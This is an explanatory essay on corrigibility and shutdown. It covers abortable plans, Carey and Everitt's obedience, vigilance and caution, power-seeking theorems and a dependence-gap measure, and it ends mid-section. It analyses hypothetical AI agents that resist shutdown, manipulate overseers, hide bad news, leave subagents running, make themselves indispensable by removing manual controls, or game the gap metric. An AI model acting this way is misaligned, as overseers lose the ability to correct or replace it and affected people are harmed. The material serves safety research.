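# Favoring plans that stay sound if the AI is removed from control

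## What it means for a plan to stay sound without the AI

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and adjusting to what happens. Its plan stays sound without it if things are left in decent order whenever the agent stops, whether because someone switches it off, a newer system replaces it, or people take back the work. Other plans work only if the agent stays in charge to the end. AI safety researchers have studied this difference in several ways since about 2015, mostly while working on the better-known problem of whether an AI would let anyone switch it off.

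In *Abortable plans*, a one-paragraph encyclopedia entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) imagined an AI told to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building microscopic, self-copying machines to do the painting. In this scenario, its designers have solved the off-switch problem, so when someone presses the button, the AI suspends itself to disk and takes no further action. The machines it has already made may well keep going, because the button controls only the AI.

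An AI with what Yudkowsky calls an abort button would have built the machines so that a person could give the abort instruction at any moment and every machine, including copies of copies, would quietly destroy itself with very little further work by the AI. Such a plan is abortable, meaning that people can readily switch it to having very low net impact on the world. That net impact includes the effects of both the half-executed plan and the abort procedure. The AI therefore has to work out how to abort the plan before the machines start copying themselves. Suppose the machines doubled every hour, starting from one. There would be about a million after twenty hours, and a single copy without the self-destruct routine could start the process again.

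An abortable plan only lets us return the world to roughly where it was, with the car unpainted, which does nothing for the goal. Aborting also relies on some part of the AI still working well enough to pass the instruction on, which is more likely when a person presses a button than when the power fails. Some plans come out well without any abort procedure. If an AI books the car into a paint shop and is switched off an hour later, the car still gets painted pink, and the owner can call to cancel at any time before the spraying starts.

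### Stopping, turning out well, and staying reversible

The paint-shop plan has three separate good qualities: the agent doesn't resist removal (any event that ends its control), its plan turns out well afterwards, and people can change or undo what it began. In ordinary work, there are cases where exactly one of these holds.

A tailor cuts a customer's only length of silk to a pattern the tailor has never written down. When the customer cancels the order that afternoon, the tailor stops and leaves without objecting, but the cuts can't be undone and nobody else can make a dress out of the pieces.

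A gardener plants a bamboo hedge that will thrive on rain alone, then refuses to return the key when the owner ends the job. The hedge does well without the gardener, and the owner happens to like it. If the owner had disliked it, removing it would have been very hard once the bamboo was established.

A volunteer starts reshelving a school library by a private system and ignores two requests to stop. By the time the head teacher steps in and ends the work, the volunteer has moved half the books. It is exam week, and pupils can't find the books they need. But the catalogue still lists every book's old place, so the staff can put the books back over a weekend.

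An AI that behaved like the tailor would pass any test that checks only whether it stops. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this gap with an AI that has begun putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately drops control of the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of the AI have to stay active for hours or days, so it has hardly shut down. Requiring the AI to obey the signal does not settle which of these the programmers should want.

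Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, distinguished turning off from cleaning up in a comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a 2022 discussion thread. He considered four ways an AI might respond when asked to turn off. It could turn off promptly and shut down the other systems it had running. It could turn off but leave those systems as they were. It could stay on, or deliberately leave debris, while trying and failing to stop the person from giving it a low reward. Or it could overpower the person and so prevent a low reward. The person's ratings get worse from the first response to the third, then jump at the fourth, because someone who has lost control cannot mark the AI down. Training this preference by rating behavior is therefore unreliable, because ratings favor a tidy shutdown only while the raters can still give a bad mark.

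### Policies, values and successors

Comparing plans exactly takes a little notation. Divide time into steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for what to do in each state. It covers more than a plan in the everyday sense, since it also fixes what the agent does when something goes wrong. If each step brings a reward $r$, a number for how good that step was, then the value of the policy from state $s$ is the expected total of rewards from there on:

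$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average weighted by probability, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot looks after a houseplant for an owner who counts each day with a living fern as worth 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot waters the fern forever, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. If the robot is removed, nobody replaces it, and the fern lasts three more days, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. A cactus is worth only 0.8 a day to the owner, but it never needs water, so its value is 8 with or without the robot. A robot that maximizes value on the assumption that it will always be there buys the fern, even though the cactus would be worth more if the robot were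 removed.

The successor is whoever or whatever acts after the AI is removed. After a shutdown, that may be nobody, as with the fern, or a fixed fallback routine, such as a program that brings a machine safely to rest. In a replacement it is another AI system, and in a takeover it is people. If the successor follows a policy $\sigma$, the same formula gives $V^{\sigma}(s)$, the value of letting the successor act from the state $s$ that the agent left behind. This value depends on both the policy and the state. A half-written program with clear notes may be worth a lot if another programmer picks it up and nothing if nobody opens the file again. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set a minimum standard for the shutdown case, which they call caution. It requires that shutting the agent down leave expected human utility at or above a neutral level.

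The state $s$ includes whatever the agent has built. The machines in the pink-car story are subagents, further systems that the agent set running and that can outlast it, and they are part of the situation that a successor inherits. (The 2015 corrigibility paper has the phrase "successor agents" for systems that an AI itself creates. A successor in the sense above is whoever comes next, usually by somebody else's choice.)

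Soares and colleagues worked with about the smallest decision problem that has a shutdown in it. The agent takes an action $a_1$. It then makes an observation $o$, which reveals whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a final action $a_2$. Nobody takes over in this model, and the agent makes the last move itself. It chooses $a_1$ to maximize

$$\sum_{o} p(o\,;a_1)\; U(a_1, o, a_2)$$

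where $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the probability of the observation given the first action, $U$ is a utility function that scores the whole course of events, and $a_2$ is whatever the agent will then find best.

The first action affects both the probability and the utility in this formula. The incentive to resist enters through the probability, because an agent that hides the button makes a press less likely. The utility depends on the first action because what the agent did at the start affects how things go after a press. In the simplest version of the model, the score for the shutdown case depends only on whether the final action counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues drop that simplification once they let the agent build other agents, because the original hardware can shut down while something it made in the first step keeps running, which is a formal version of the pink-car problem.

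### From stoppable subsystems to abortable plans

The same paper introduced corrigibility as a technical term. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

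Only the demand about subsystems extends beyond the agent itself. In a construction project where all the heavy machinery will run on software the AI has yet to write, the AI can write it so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but that may take time and computing power that could have gone into the building. Soares and colleagues left open how much the AI should devote to this. They did rule out "at all costs", because an agent following that rule might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

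They also doubted that designers could fix the problem by adding penalties for building agents without shutdown buttons, for deception, and so on. An agent that still stands to gain from deceiving its programmers, for example, will search for ways to do it that the penalty's definition misses. They thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if people expect the search to fail.

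Yudkowsky was one of that paper's four authors, and the 2016 entry on abortability adds the requirement that little should remain after the stop. A subsystem can obey the stop command and still leave a mess. For example, a million nanomachines could all stop on command and still be scattered around the garage. Yudkowsky therefore filed the entry under "Low impact".

By 2022 Yudkowsky had combined the two requirements into one principle, "Shutdownability/abortability". It comes from an online novel in which the people of a fictional world, dath ilan, have worked out in advance how they would build a limited AI if they ever had to do it in a hurry. The principle is one of fourteen in the summary of a list that a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The AI should let people switch it off, and it should "build off-switches into its machines and plans" that people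 can press to reduce the impacts. The longer text gives the example of an animated broom filling a cauldron. An off-switch on that broom is not much use if the broom has already animated other brooms that have none.

The list ends with a more ambitious possibility, an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to come up with abortability even if its operators had never thought of it. The fictional engineers admire the idea but consider it too hard to define precisely for anything they had to build quickly.

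Before publishing the list, Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a better one in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied with fifteen points, written in about forty minutes, that do not include abortability. The closest point describes an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, and for which finishing the task is part of the simplest way to achieve that. Such an AI has little reason to resist removal, but Kulveit's wording doesn't require it to leave things in good order. One reader objected that a strong AI with this goal might destroy the world so that nobody could ever build it again.

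Another reader took the point more kindly, as a description of a teacher who aims to become unnecessary. This commenter argued that people would think badly of a teacher who ended their own life on the first day for fear of harming the pupils, and just as badly of one who kept the pupils from learning enough to take over the class. The second teacher resembles an agent whose plans work only while it runs them. Other contributors to the thread discussed subagents. One advised against outsourcing any work to other agents ("Definitely no children!!!"), and another preferred an AI that builds no other intelligent agents but wanted any that it did build to be corrigible.

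In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) explores a proposal close to Kulveit's, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down, and meets the same difficulty. Before shutting down, the AI might release other powerful AI systems, for example to make sure its own shutdown worked. Conitzer therefore asks for a quick, graceful shutdown that barely influences the world, and treats research on keeping an AI's changes small or reversible as a complement to the proposal.

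The preference for plans that survive the agent's removal has no settled name. It appears as abortability, caution, graceful shutdown, and one clause in the definition of corrigibility, but these are not interchangeable. An abortable plan leaves a small footprint, and a cautious agent leaves people no worse off than the neutral level, but neither condition requires that anyone can finish the job. There is also no established method for training the preference under any of these names. Yudkowsky's and Kulveit's lists describe what a designer would want from a system, but not how to achieve it.

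## Measuring how much a plan depends on the AI

Training an agent to prefer plans that survive its removal requires a way to score plans on that quality. The removal value of a plan is the expected outcome if the agent follows the plan up to a given moment and the successor acts from then on. The dependence gap is the expected outcome if the agent stays in control, minus the removal value. Neither name is standard, but both quantities are easy to write in the notation for policies and values.

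Suppose the agent follows a policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, removal comes at step $t$, and the successor then follows a policy $\sigma$. The removal value is

$$R_t(\pi,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{t-1}r_{t-1}+\gamma^{t}\,V^{\sigma}(s_t)\right]$$

The agent collects the rewards up to $r_{t-1}$ before it goes, and $V^{\sigma}(s_t)$ is what the successor can make of the state it inherits. The dependence gap is

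$$G_t(\pi,\sigma)=V^{\pi}(s_0)-R_t(\pi,\sigma)=\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s_t)-V^{\sigma}(s_t)\right]$$

Rewards earned before the removal cancel, because they are the same whether or not the agent is removed. For the houseplant robot, removal on the first day lowers the total discounted reward from 10 to 2.71 if the plant is a fern, a gap of 7.29, and doesn't change it if the plant is a cactus. If removal comes after ten days of watering, the fern's gap is 7.29 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.54. The fern dies just as quickly after removal, but the loss is discounted more because it starts ten days later.

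### A water plant with two plans

In another example with invented numbers, a town puts an AI in charge of its water plant. The benefit to residents runs from 0 (no usable water) to 100 (the best service the plant can give).

Under plan A, the AI runs the water plant, resetting the pumps and the chemical doses every few minutes by a method that nobody else knows. If the AI is removed, the staff can keep the pumps running but can't get the doses right, and everyone has to boil their water. Under plan B, the AI builds a simpler control system that the staff can run. This system is slightly less efficient, but it works nearly as well when the staff run it as when the AI does.

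| | AI stays | Removal value | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Plan B | 90 | 85 | 5 |

These figures assume that the staff take over, that they do so once the plan is running, that benefit to the residents is the right measure, and that an average over good and bad luck is enough. Choosing differently on any of the four can change the result.

The size of the gap depends on what replaces the AI. If another AI with the same skills and all the old logs took over on the first day instead of the staff, plan A might still be worth 95, and its gap would fall from 80 to 5 although the plan had not changed. A company that expects to replace each model with a newer one could therefore honestly report a small gap for a plan that leaves the town unable to manage without an AI.

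Timing matters most for plan B, because the AI has to take out the old controls before the new ones work. Suppose the building takes ten weeks. In nine of them, the staff could get 85 out of the plant with either the old controls or the new ones. In the changeover week, neither set works and the removal value drops to 5. Averaged over the ten weeks, plan B has a removal value of 77 and a gap of 13. In the worst week it has a removal value of 5 and a gap of 85, both worse than plan A's if plan A's removal value is 20 throughout. The average is reasonable for a power failure that could come at any time. The worst case is a better guide if an attacker might choose the moment, or if a single week of bad water would do harm that later good service couldn't make up for.

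The AI's own objective is a poor measure of what the town loses when the AI is removed, because a flawed objective is one of the main reasons for wanting to remove an AI in the first place. Suppose the objective depends only on litres pumped. Under plan A, the pumps keep running after the removal, so the measured gap is close to zero, even though the residents can't safely drink the water.

Even when all four choices are made well, a small gap doesn't by itself show that a plan is good. If the AI wrecked the pumps on arrival, the residents would get nothing with or without it, and the gap would be 0. The AI could also close plan A's gap by running the plant as badly as the staff would, so that the plan scored 20 either way. An agent trained only to reduce its gap might well learn to do this, since it is easier than teaching the staff. An objective that uses the gap therefore also needs to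 reward a high removal value, or at least set a minimum for it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt proposed such a floor, as one of three conditions on an agent that people can shut down. Their model, which they call a shutdown problem, keeps the two decisions of Soares and colleagues' model and puts a human's request between them:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

The first decision, $D_1$, can influence the human's request $H$, where $H=0$ is a request to shut down. The second decision, $D_2$, normally determines whether the AI shuts down. $S=0$ means that the AI and all its subagents have actually shut down, and $U$ is the utility of the outcome to the human. Separating $D_2$ from $S$ allows for cases like the pink-car machines, and for a human who turns the AI off regardless of its decision.

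Two decisions are enough to describe a longer process one moment at a time. At each moment, $D_2$ is the AI's current choice and $D_1$ is everything it has done before.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the model with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. A person is equally likely to value the conversation or dislike it. Continuing is worth +1 if they value it and −1 if they dislike it, and shutting down is worth 0. The bot can also manipulate the person, which reverses their request. A bot that obeys without manipulating the person gets +1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of ½. A bot that manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what they ask also averages ½, because the two reversals cancel out.

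Obedience is the condition that separates these two bots. In symbols it is

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that we set the request to "shut down", regardless of what the person would have said. An obedient agent therefore has to stop even for requests that would never come up in practice. The manipulative bot fails this requirement because it continues when told to stop.

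An obedient agent is not much use if nobody gives the right order. Vigilance concerns the human's side. If $i$ is everything the person can observe when making the request, a vigilant person satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid i] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the utility that would follow from a shutdown. In words, they ask for a shutdown whenever they should expect it to go better than carrying on. They may also ask when there is no need, so someone who always demands a shutdown counts as vigilant. The condition on the agent is that it must ensure this vigilance with probability one. It can't hide bad news that would have made the person stop it.

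Carey and Everitt's formula for vigilance compares letting the agent proceed with shutting it down, but their prose describes vigilance as asking for a shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has negative expected utility. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) repeat the prose version in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. The two versions can give different results when both options are bad.

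An AI can create that situation by making itself indispensable. Suppose 0 now stands for the water service the town had before the AI arrived. The AI spends its first months removing the manual valves, then runs the plant rather poorly, at −10. Switching it off would leave the town at −50, so a vigilant person who compares the two leaves it on. The AI has avoided shutdown without deceiving anyone or disobeying, because it would have shut down if asked, but nobody has any reason to ask.

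Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole. An agent is cautious if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility if the AI makes its first decision as planned and is then shut down regardless of what happens. It is a removal value measured in human utility, where the successor is whoever or whatever is there after the shutdown. The AI that ripped out the valves has a removal value of −50 and fails.

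Zero is the neutral level, and it can stand for any level of utility that people want to require, because adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing else. The level they choose can determine whether a plan passes. On the original scale for the water plant, if the neutral level is 50, plan B passes with 35 to spare and plan A fails by 30. If the neutral level is 10, both pass. Caution also sets no upper limit on the dependence gap. An AI that brought a town a utility of 1,000 while running and exactly 0 after a shutdown would count as cautious, even though no sensible person would ever turn it off.

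Another weakness of the formula is that it takes an average. Carey and Everitt describe caution as meaning that the agent "can always be shut down without disutility", and Gunter and colleagues similarly write that shutting down is never harmful. But suppose a shutdown is worth +10 in nine situations out of ten and −80 in the tenth. The average is +1, so the agent counts as cautious, even though people in the tenth situation can't shut it down without harm. Guaranteeing that shutdown is never harmful would require the condition to hold in each situation separately.

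### What the three conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that any such agent is beneficial, meaning that the expected utility of its policy is at least zero.

The proof, which Carey and Everitt give as a short chain of inequalities, sorts situations by what the person can observe. In some, shutting down looks better than carrying on. A vigilant person then asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the outcome is the same as the shutdown outcome. In all the others, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. Either way the result is no worse than a shutdown would have been. Averaging over every situation gives

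$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0$$

Obedience and vigilance give the left-hand inequality, and caution gives the right-hand one. For example, suppose carrying on is worth 30 or −20 with equal chance, and shutting down is worth 5 in both cases. The person can tell which case they are in and stops the agent only in the bad one, so the expected utility is the average of 30 and 5, or 17.5. That is more than the 5 from always shutting down, which is itself above zero.

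The guarantee is fairly modest, since it only ensures that people come out no worse than neutral on average. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person lets the agent continue as long as the cure and the manipulation together are worth more than a shutdown.

Shutdown instructability depends only on an agent's behavior and its consequences, whereas the older definition of corrigibility is partly about what the agent attempts. In principle, we can therefore test for shutdown instructability without looking inside the agent. The result holds only for that agent with a particular person, because someone else might miss the warning signs.

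An agent can also be beneficial without waiting for instructions. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever the person's information implies that it should, whether or not they ask. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee a beneficial policy, by nearly the same proof. The manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned, since it works out what the person values and stops when it should, but most people would not say that the person is in control of it.

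### Non-obstruction and the indispensable agent

One way to tell the two chatbots apart is to ask what would happen if the person changed their mind. Carey and Everitt formalize this test as non-obstruction, an idea they credit to the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Take a list of ways in which the person's values might change, each with a matching change in what they ask for. Someone who comes to like the chatbot, for instance, might stop asking it to shut down. The agent keeps the same policy throughout. It is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list,

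$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$$

The manipulative chatbot fails this test if the person comes to care only about being obeyed. Its expected utility is then −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values that leaves a vigilant person vigilant. The forward direction holds because changing what the person wants doesn't affect whether the agent obeys a given order, and the theorem considers only changes that preserve vigilance. Both conditions therefore still hold after the change, and the left-hand inequality in the earlier proof follows.

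Conversely, suppose the agent would disobey in some rare situation. We can then describe a person who makes a request in that situation and for whom being ignored is as harmful as we like. A shutdown would have been better for that person than the agent's policy, so the agent is obstructive. A similar argument works for a lapse in vigilance. The definitions therefore require certainty rather than high probability, and obedience covers requests that never actually arise.

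Caution is not part of the theorem. Non-obstruction requires a dependence gap of at least zero under each set of values but sets no upper limit, so an agent whose plan depends on its presence passes easily. Even the AI that ripped out the valves passes, because leaving it on scores −10, while shutting it down after its first decision, when the valves are already gone, scores −50. In effect, the AI improves its result by making the alternative worse. A comparison with a town that had never installed the AI would catch the problem, since that town scores 0.

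This loophole can exist even if the AI does not scheme to stay in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a gradual version in which whole economies come to rely on automated systems and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. It compares this dependence to reliance on a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. A modern army would be under pressure to keep its AI because its rivals would outmatch it otherwise.

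*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that an organization can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch while having no workable alternative to the system. It suggests maintaining independent fallback systems, people who retain their expertise, and tested transition procedures. These remedies improve the successor without changing the AI's plan. If the water plant's staff practiced dosing by hand every month, the removal value of plan A might rise from 20 to 50, which would reduce the gap from 80 to 50. That may be easier than changing how the AI plans, but it relies on the town keeping up the drills through years when it never needs them.

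### The utility function nobody can write down

The main objection to caution, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that its definition contains $U$, the human's true utility function. Vigilance has the same problem. If designers had $U$, they could build an agent that maximized it, and there would be much less need for human instructions. Corrigibility is also supposed to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, and a method that needs the correct function as an input can't do that.

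They reply that the definitions give other methods a target. Several existing techniques aim at something close to vigilance or caution without full knowledge of human values. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or researchers could inspect an agent's internal workings for signs of lying. Impact measures aim for caution by favoring actions with small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, and they leave it to future work to find out when an approximation is close enough to be safe.

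I'd put the reply more strongly in the case of caution than in the case of vigilance.

Caution concerns only what happens after a shutdown, and the designers only have to judge whether that outcome is above or below a threshold. The plant's staff could probably tell whether the town would still have drinkable water, even if they could never rank every possible outcome. Vigilance requires comparing a shutdown with whatever the AI would otherwise have done, which may be much harder to foresee. But caution still involves an average, so the designers would need some idea of how bad the rare disasters are.

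In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) similarly objects that relying on an explicit human utility baseline limits practical use. Nayebi's alternative gives an assistant separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, with the safety scores taking priority. Nayebi also proves, in a one-round model, that an agent can be corrigible without having a net benefit, and vice versa.

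To show that the proposed assistant brings a net benefit, Nayebi then has to assume both vigilance and caution. In this version, caution means that an immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value in the assistant's starting situation. The assistant's actions can't affect that value, so the assumption leaves out the case caution was meant to cover, in which an agent makes its own shutdown harmful.

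Other proposals don't themselves ensure that a shutdown leaves things in a safe state. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown, and says that vigilance and caution can come from the original goal, but a goal of pumping as many litres as possible probably wouldn't provide them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, don't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. An AI running plan A could meet all these conditions. Carey and Everitt give a guarantee for utility indifference, an older method that uses compensating rewards, but it holds only if, among other conditions, every policy available to the agent is already cautious.

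Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it has entered them, and the modeler can choose to count only harmless shutdowns as safe. This replaces a utility function with a list, which is easier to write. But the list only records whether a state is safe, so it can't show that one harmless shutdown leaves people much better off than another.

The objection is much less serious for experiments, because the people who build a test environment also write its scoring rule. They can run a plan to the end with the agent in place, run it again with a successor taking over at step $t$, and calculate the difference between the two scores. Estimating the average difference takes many runs, and estimating the worst case requires trying every step at which the agent might be removed. A real water plant has no agreed scoring rule, but its managers can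 schedule a day on which the staff run it without the AI and check whether the water is fit to drink.

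## Why ordinary optimization favors plans that need the agent

Ordinary training rewards an agent for how things go while it is acting, so the removal value of its plan doesn't affect the score. That alone would lead an AI to choose plan A for the water plant, since 100 is more than 90. The power-seeking theorems, a group of mathematical results about which actions suit many different goals, point to a stronger effect. For most goals an agent might have, the best plan keeps many options open, and those options are worth much less if nobody remains to choose well among them.

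### A hall with three doors

In a simple example, a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a cupboard where it will switch off for good, and the other leads to a hall, from which it can go into a kitchen, a library or a workshop and stay. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. We don't know the robot's goal, so we give each of the four places an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each place is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four lie beyond the hall, so the hall is the right choice for 3/4 of goals.

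In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put a number on how much an agent can do from a given state. They call it POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent with that reward function could get from state $s$ onwards. POWER averages over many reward functions, so it is high where an agent could do well at many different goals. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

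The robot's POWER is 1/2 in the cupboard. In the hall it is 3/4, because the largest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average. The hall's extra quarter comes entirely from the assumption that the robot will still be there to pick the best room.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

The argument doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. If a goal puts the cupboard first, say with 10 for the cupboard, 6 for the kitchen, 3 for the library and 1 for the workshop, then swapping the cupboard's reward with any room's gives a goal for which the hall is best. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four numbers, 6 put the 10 in the cupboard and 18 put it in a room. Any four different numbers give the same split.

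Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. They say a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true at least as often as its opposite. They prove that when the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, up to a relabeling of states, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving toward the larger set of options is also optimal for most reward functions. These results hold at any discount factor, but they require exact symmetries that many environments lack.

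Another of their theorems, which needs less symmetry, covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so all that matters is the state or repeating cycle of states where the agent settles. If it could settle in any of several single states, then for any given one of them, the best policy under most reward functions settles elsewhere. A robot may still pass through one of these states, as when it pauses in the middle of a room. But it can't pass through shutdown if shutdown is a state with no exit, so most optimal policies avoid shutdown completely.

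This doesn't mean that most agents would try to run forever. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man about to meet a ghost. The "game over" screen shows the game's final state, and a player who escapes can still reach thousands of different final states. Under most reward functions, escaping now is therefore better, even if the game ends later. Such an agent delays its removal until it has arranged the ending that scores best.

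Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot crossing a room to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. People who later take over from the robot also benefit, since they inherit an intact vase. But the theorems cover only what the agent itself could do next, so an option that only the agent knows how to use counts as much as one that anyone could use.

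The results assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and a perfectly optimal policy. Even then, seeking POWER isn't always optimal, because a state with many options may be too far out of the way to be worth reaching for most goals.

### Agents that are not optimal

No AI working in the real world is perfectly optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that extends power-seeking from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality altogether. Its version depends on whether we can redirect a way of making decisions by changing one of its inputs, such as a reward function.

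Suppose $A$ is a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. A decision procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if we can rearrange every input setting that makes it choose $A$ into one that makes it choose $B$. If there are $n$ ways to do this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that lead to $B$ as to $A$. For the robot, $A$ is the cupboard, $B$ is the three rooms and $n$ is 3.

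The procedure doesn't have to be sensible. A robot that always looks for the lowest reward also chooses the hall for 3/4 of goals, because the worst of the four places is usually one of the rooms. Turner and Tadepalli show that any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. Even picking a destination at random is retargetable, though moving at random is not. They compare this to driving, where turning the wheel at random won't take the driver to a randomly chosen destination. A robot that always walks into the cupboard, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable either.

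Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. They also consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In their analysis, it stays in the first room only if a key is worth more than a sword, and it leaves to fetch the sword if the two rewards are swapped.

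Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will usually be more retargetable, since we want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. If so, weak agents may look safe only because they can't yet learn the long series of actions needed to stay switched on. Turner and Tadepalli extrapolate this part of the argument from a video game.

### What training leaves undecided

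One objection to this counting is that developers don't choose goals at random. They train an agent until it behaves well, which rules out most of the bad goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal.

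In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit this training perfectly. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end.

Suppose the trained agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on, and neither choice leads back to anything it saw in training. Shutting down gives a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ once. Carrying on lets the agent return repeatedly to a state that gives $r_{\text{room}}$ on each visit. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If $V$ is greater than 1, shutting down can be the best choice only if $r_{\text{end}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{room}}$.

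Swapping the two rewards gives a new goal under which carrying on yields at least $r_{\text{end}} \times V$ and shutting down yields only $r_{\text{room}}$, so the agent should carry on. The new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one, because neither state came up in training. If there are $n$ states like this to return to, each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to $n$ goals that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 percent when $n = 9$.

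The condition on $V$ is fairly easy to meet if the agent is patient. For example, once the discount factor reaches about 0.9, a state qualifies if the agent reaches it on the fifth step and can revisit it every ten steps after that.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal drawn at random from those compatible with its training. The environment has finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the new situation is cut off from everything in training. The result depends most on the random draw. Training may well favor some compatible goals over others, and if it favored those that treat shutdown as acceptable, the 90 percent figure would be weak evidence about real agents. The proof does show that good behavior in training isn't enough to establish that an agent will accept shutdown in a new situation,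 because training doesn't fix the rewards for unseen states.

### When somebody else picks the room

None of these models includes a successor. Shutdown is a state with a reward attached, and nobody acts afterwards. In practice, people often remove an AI because they want someone else to continue the work. The calculation below, which is original and not a published result, uses the robot in the hall to show what difference a successor makes.

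Suppose someone removes the robot as soon as it reaches the hall, and a successor picks the room. We still score the outcome by the robot's goal. The cupboard's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below some number $x$ is $x$. The share of goals for which the hall is better therefore equals the average reward the robot can expect from the hall.

| Who picks the room | Expected reward from the hall | Share of goals that favor the hall |
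|---|---|---|
| The robot | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A successor choosing at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A successor with the robot's goal | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A successor with the opposite goal | 1/4 | 1/4 |

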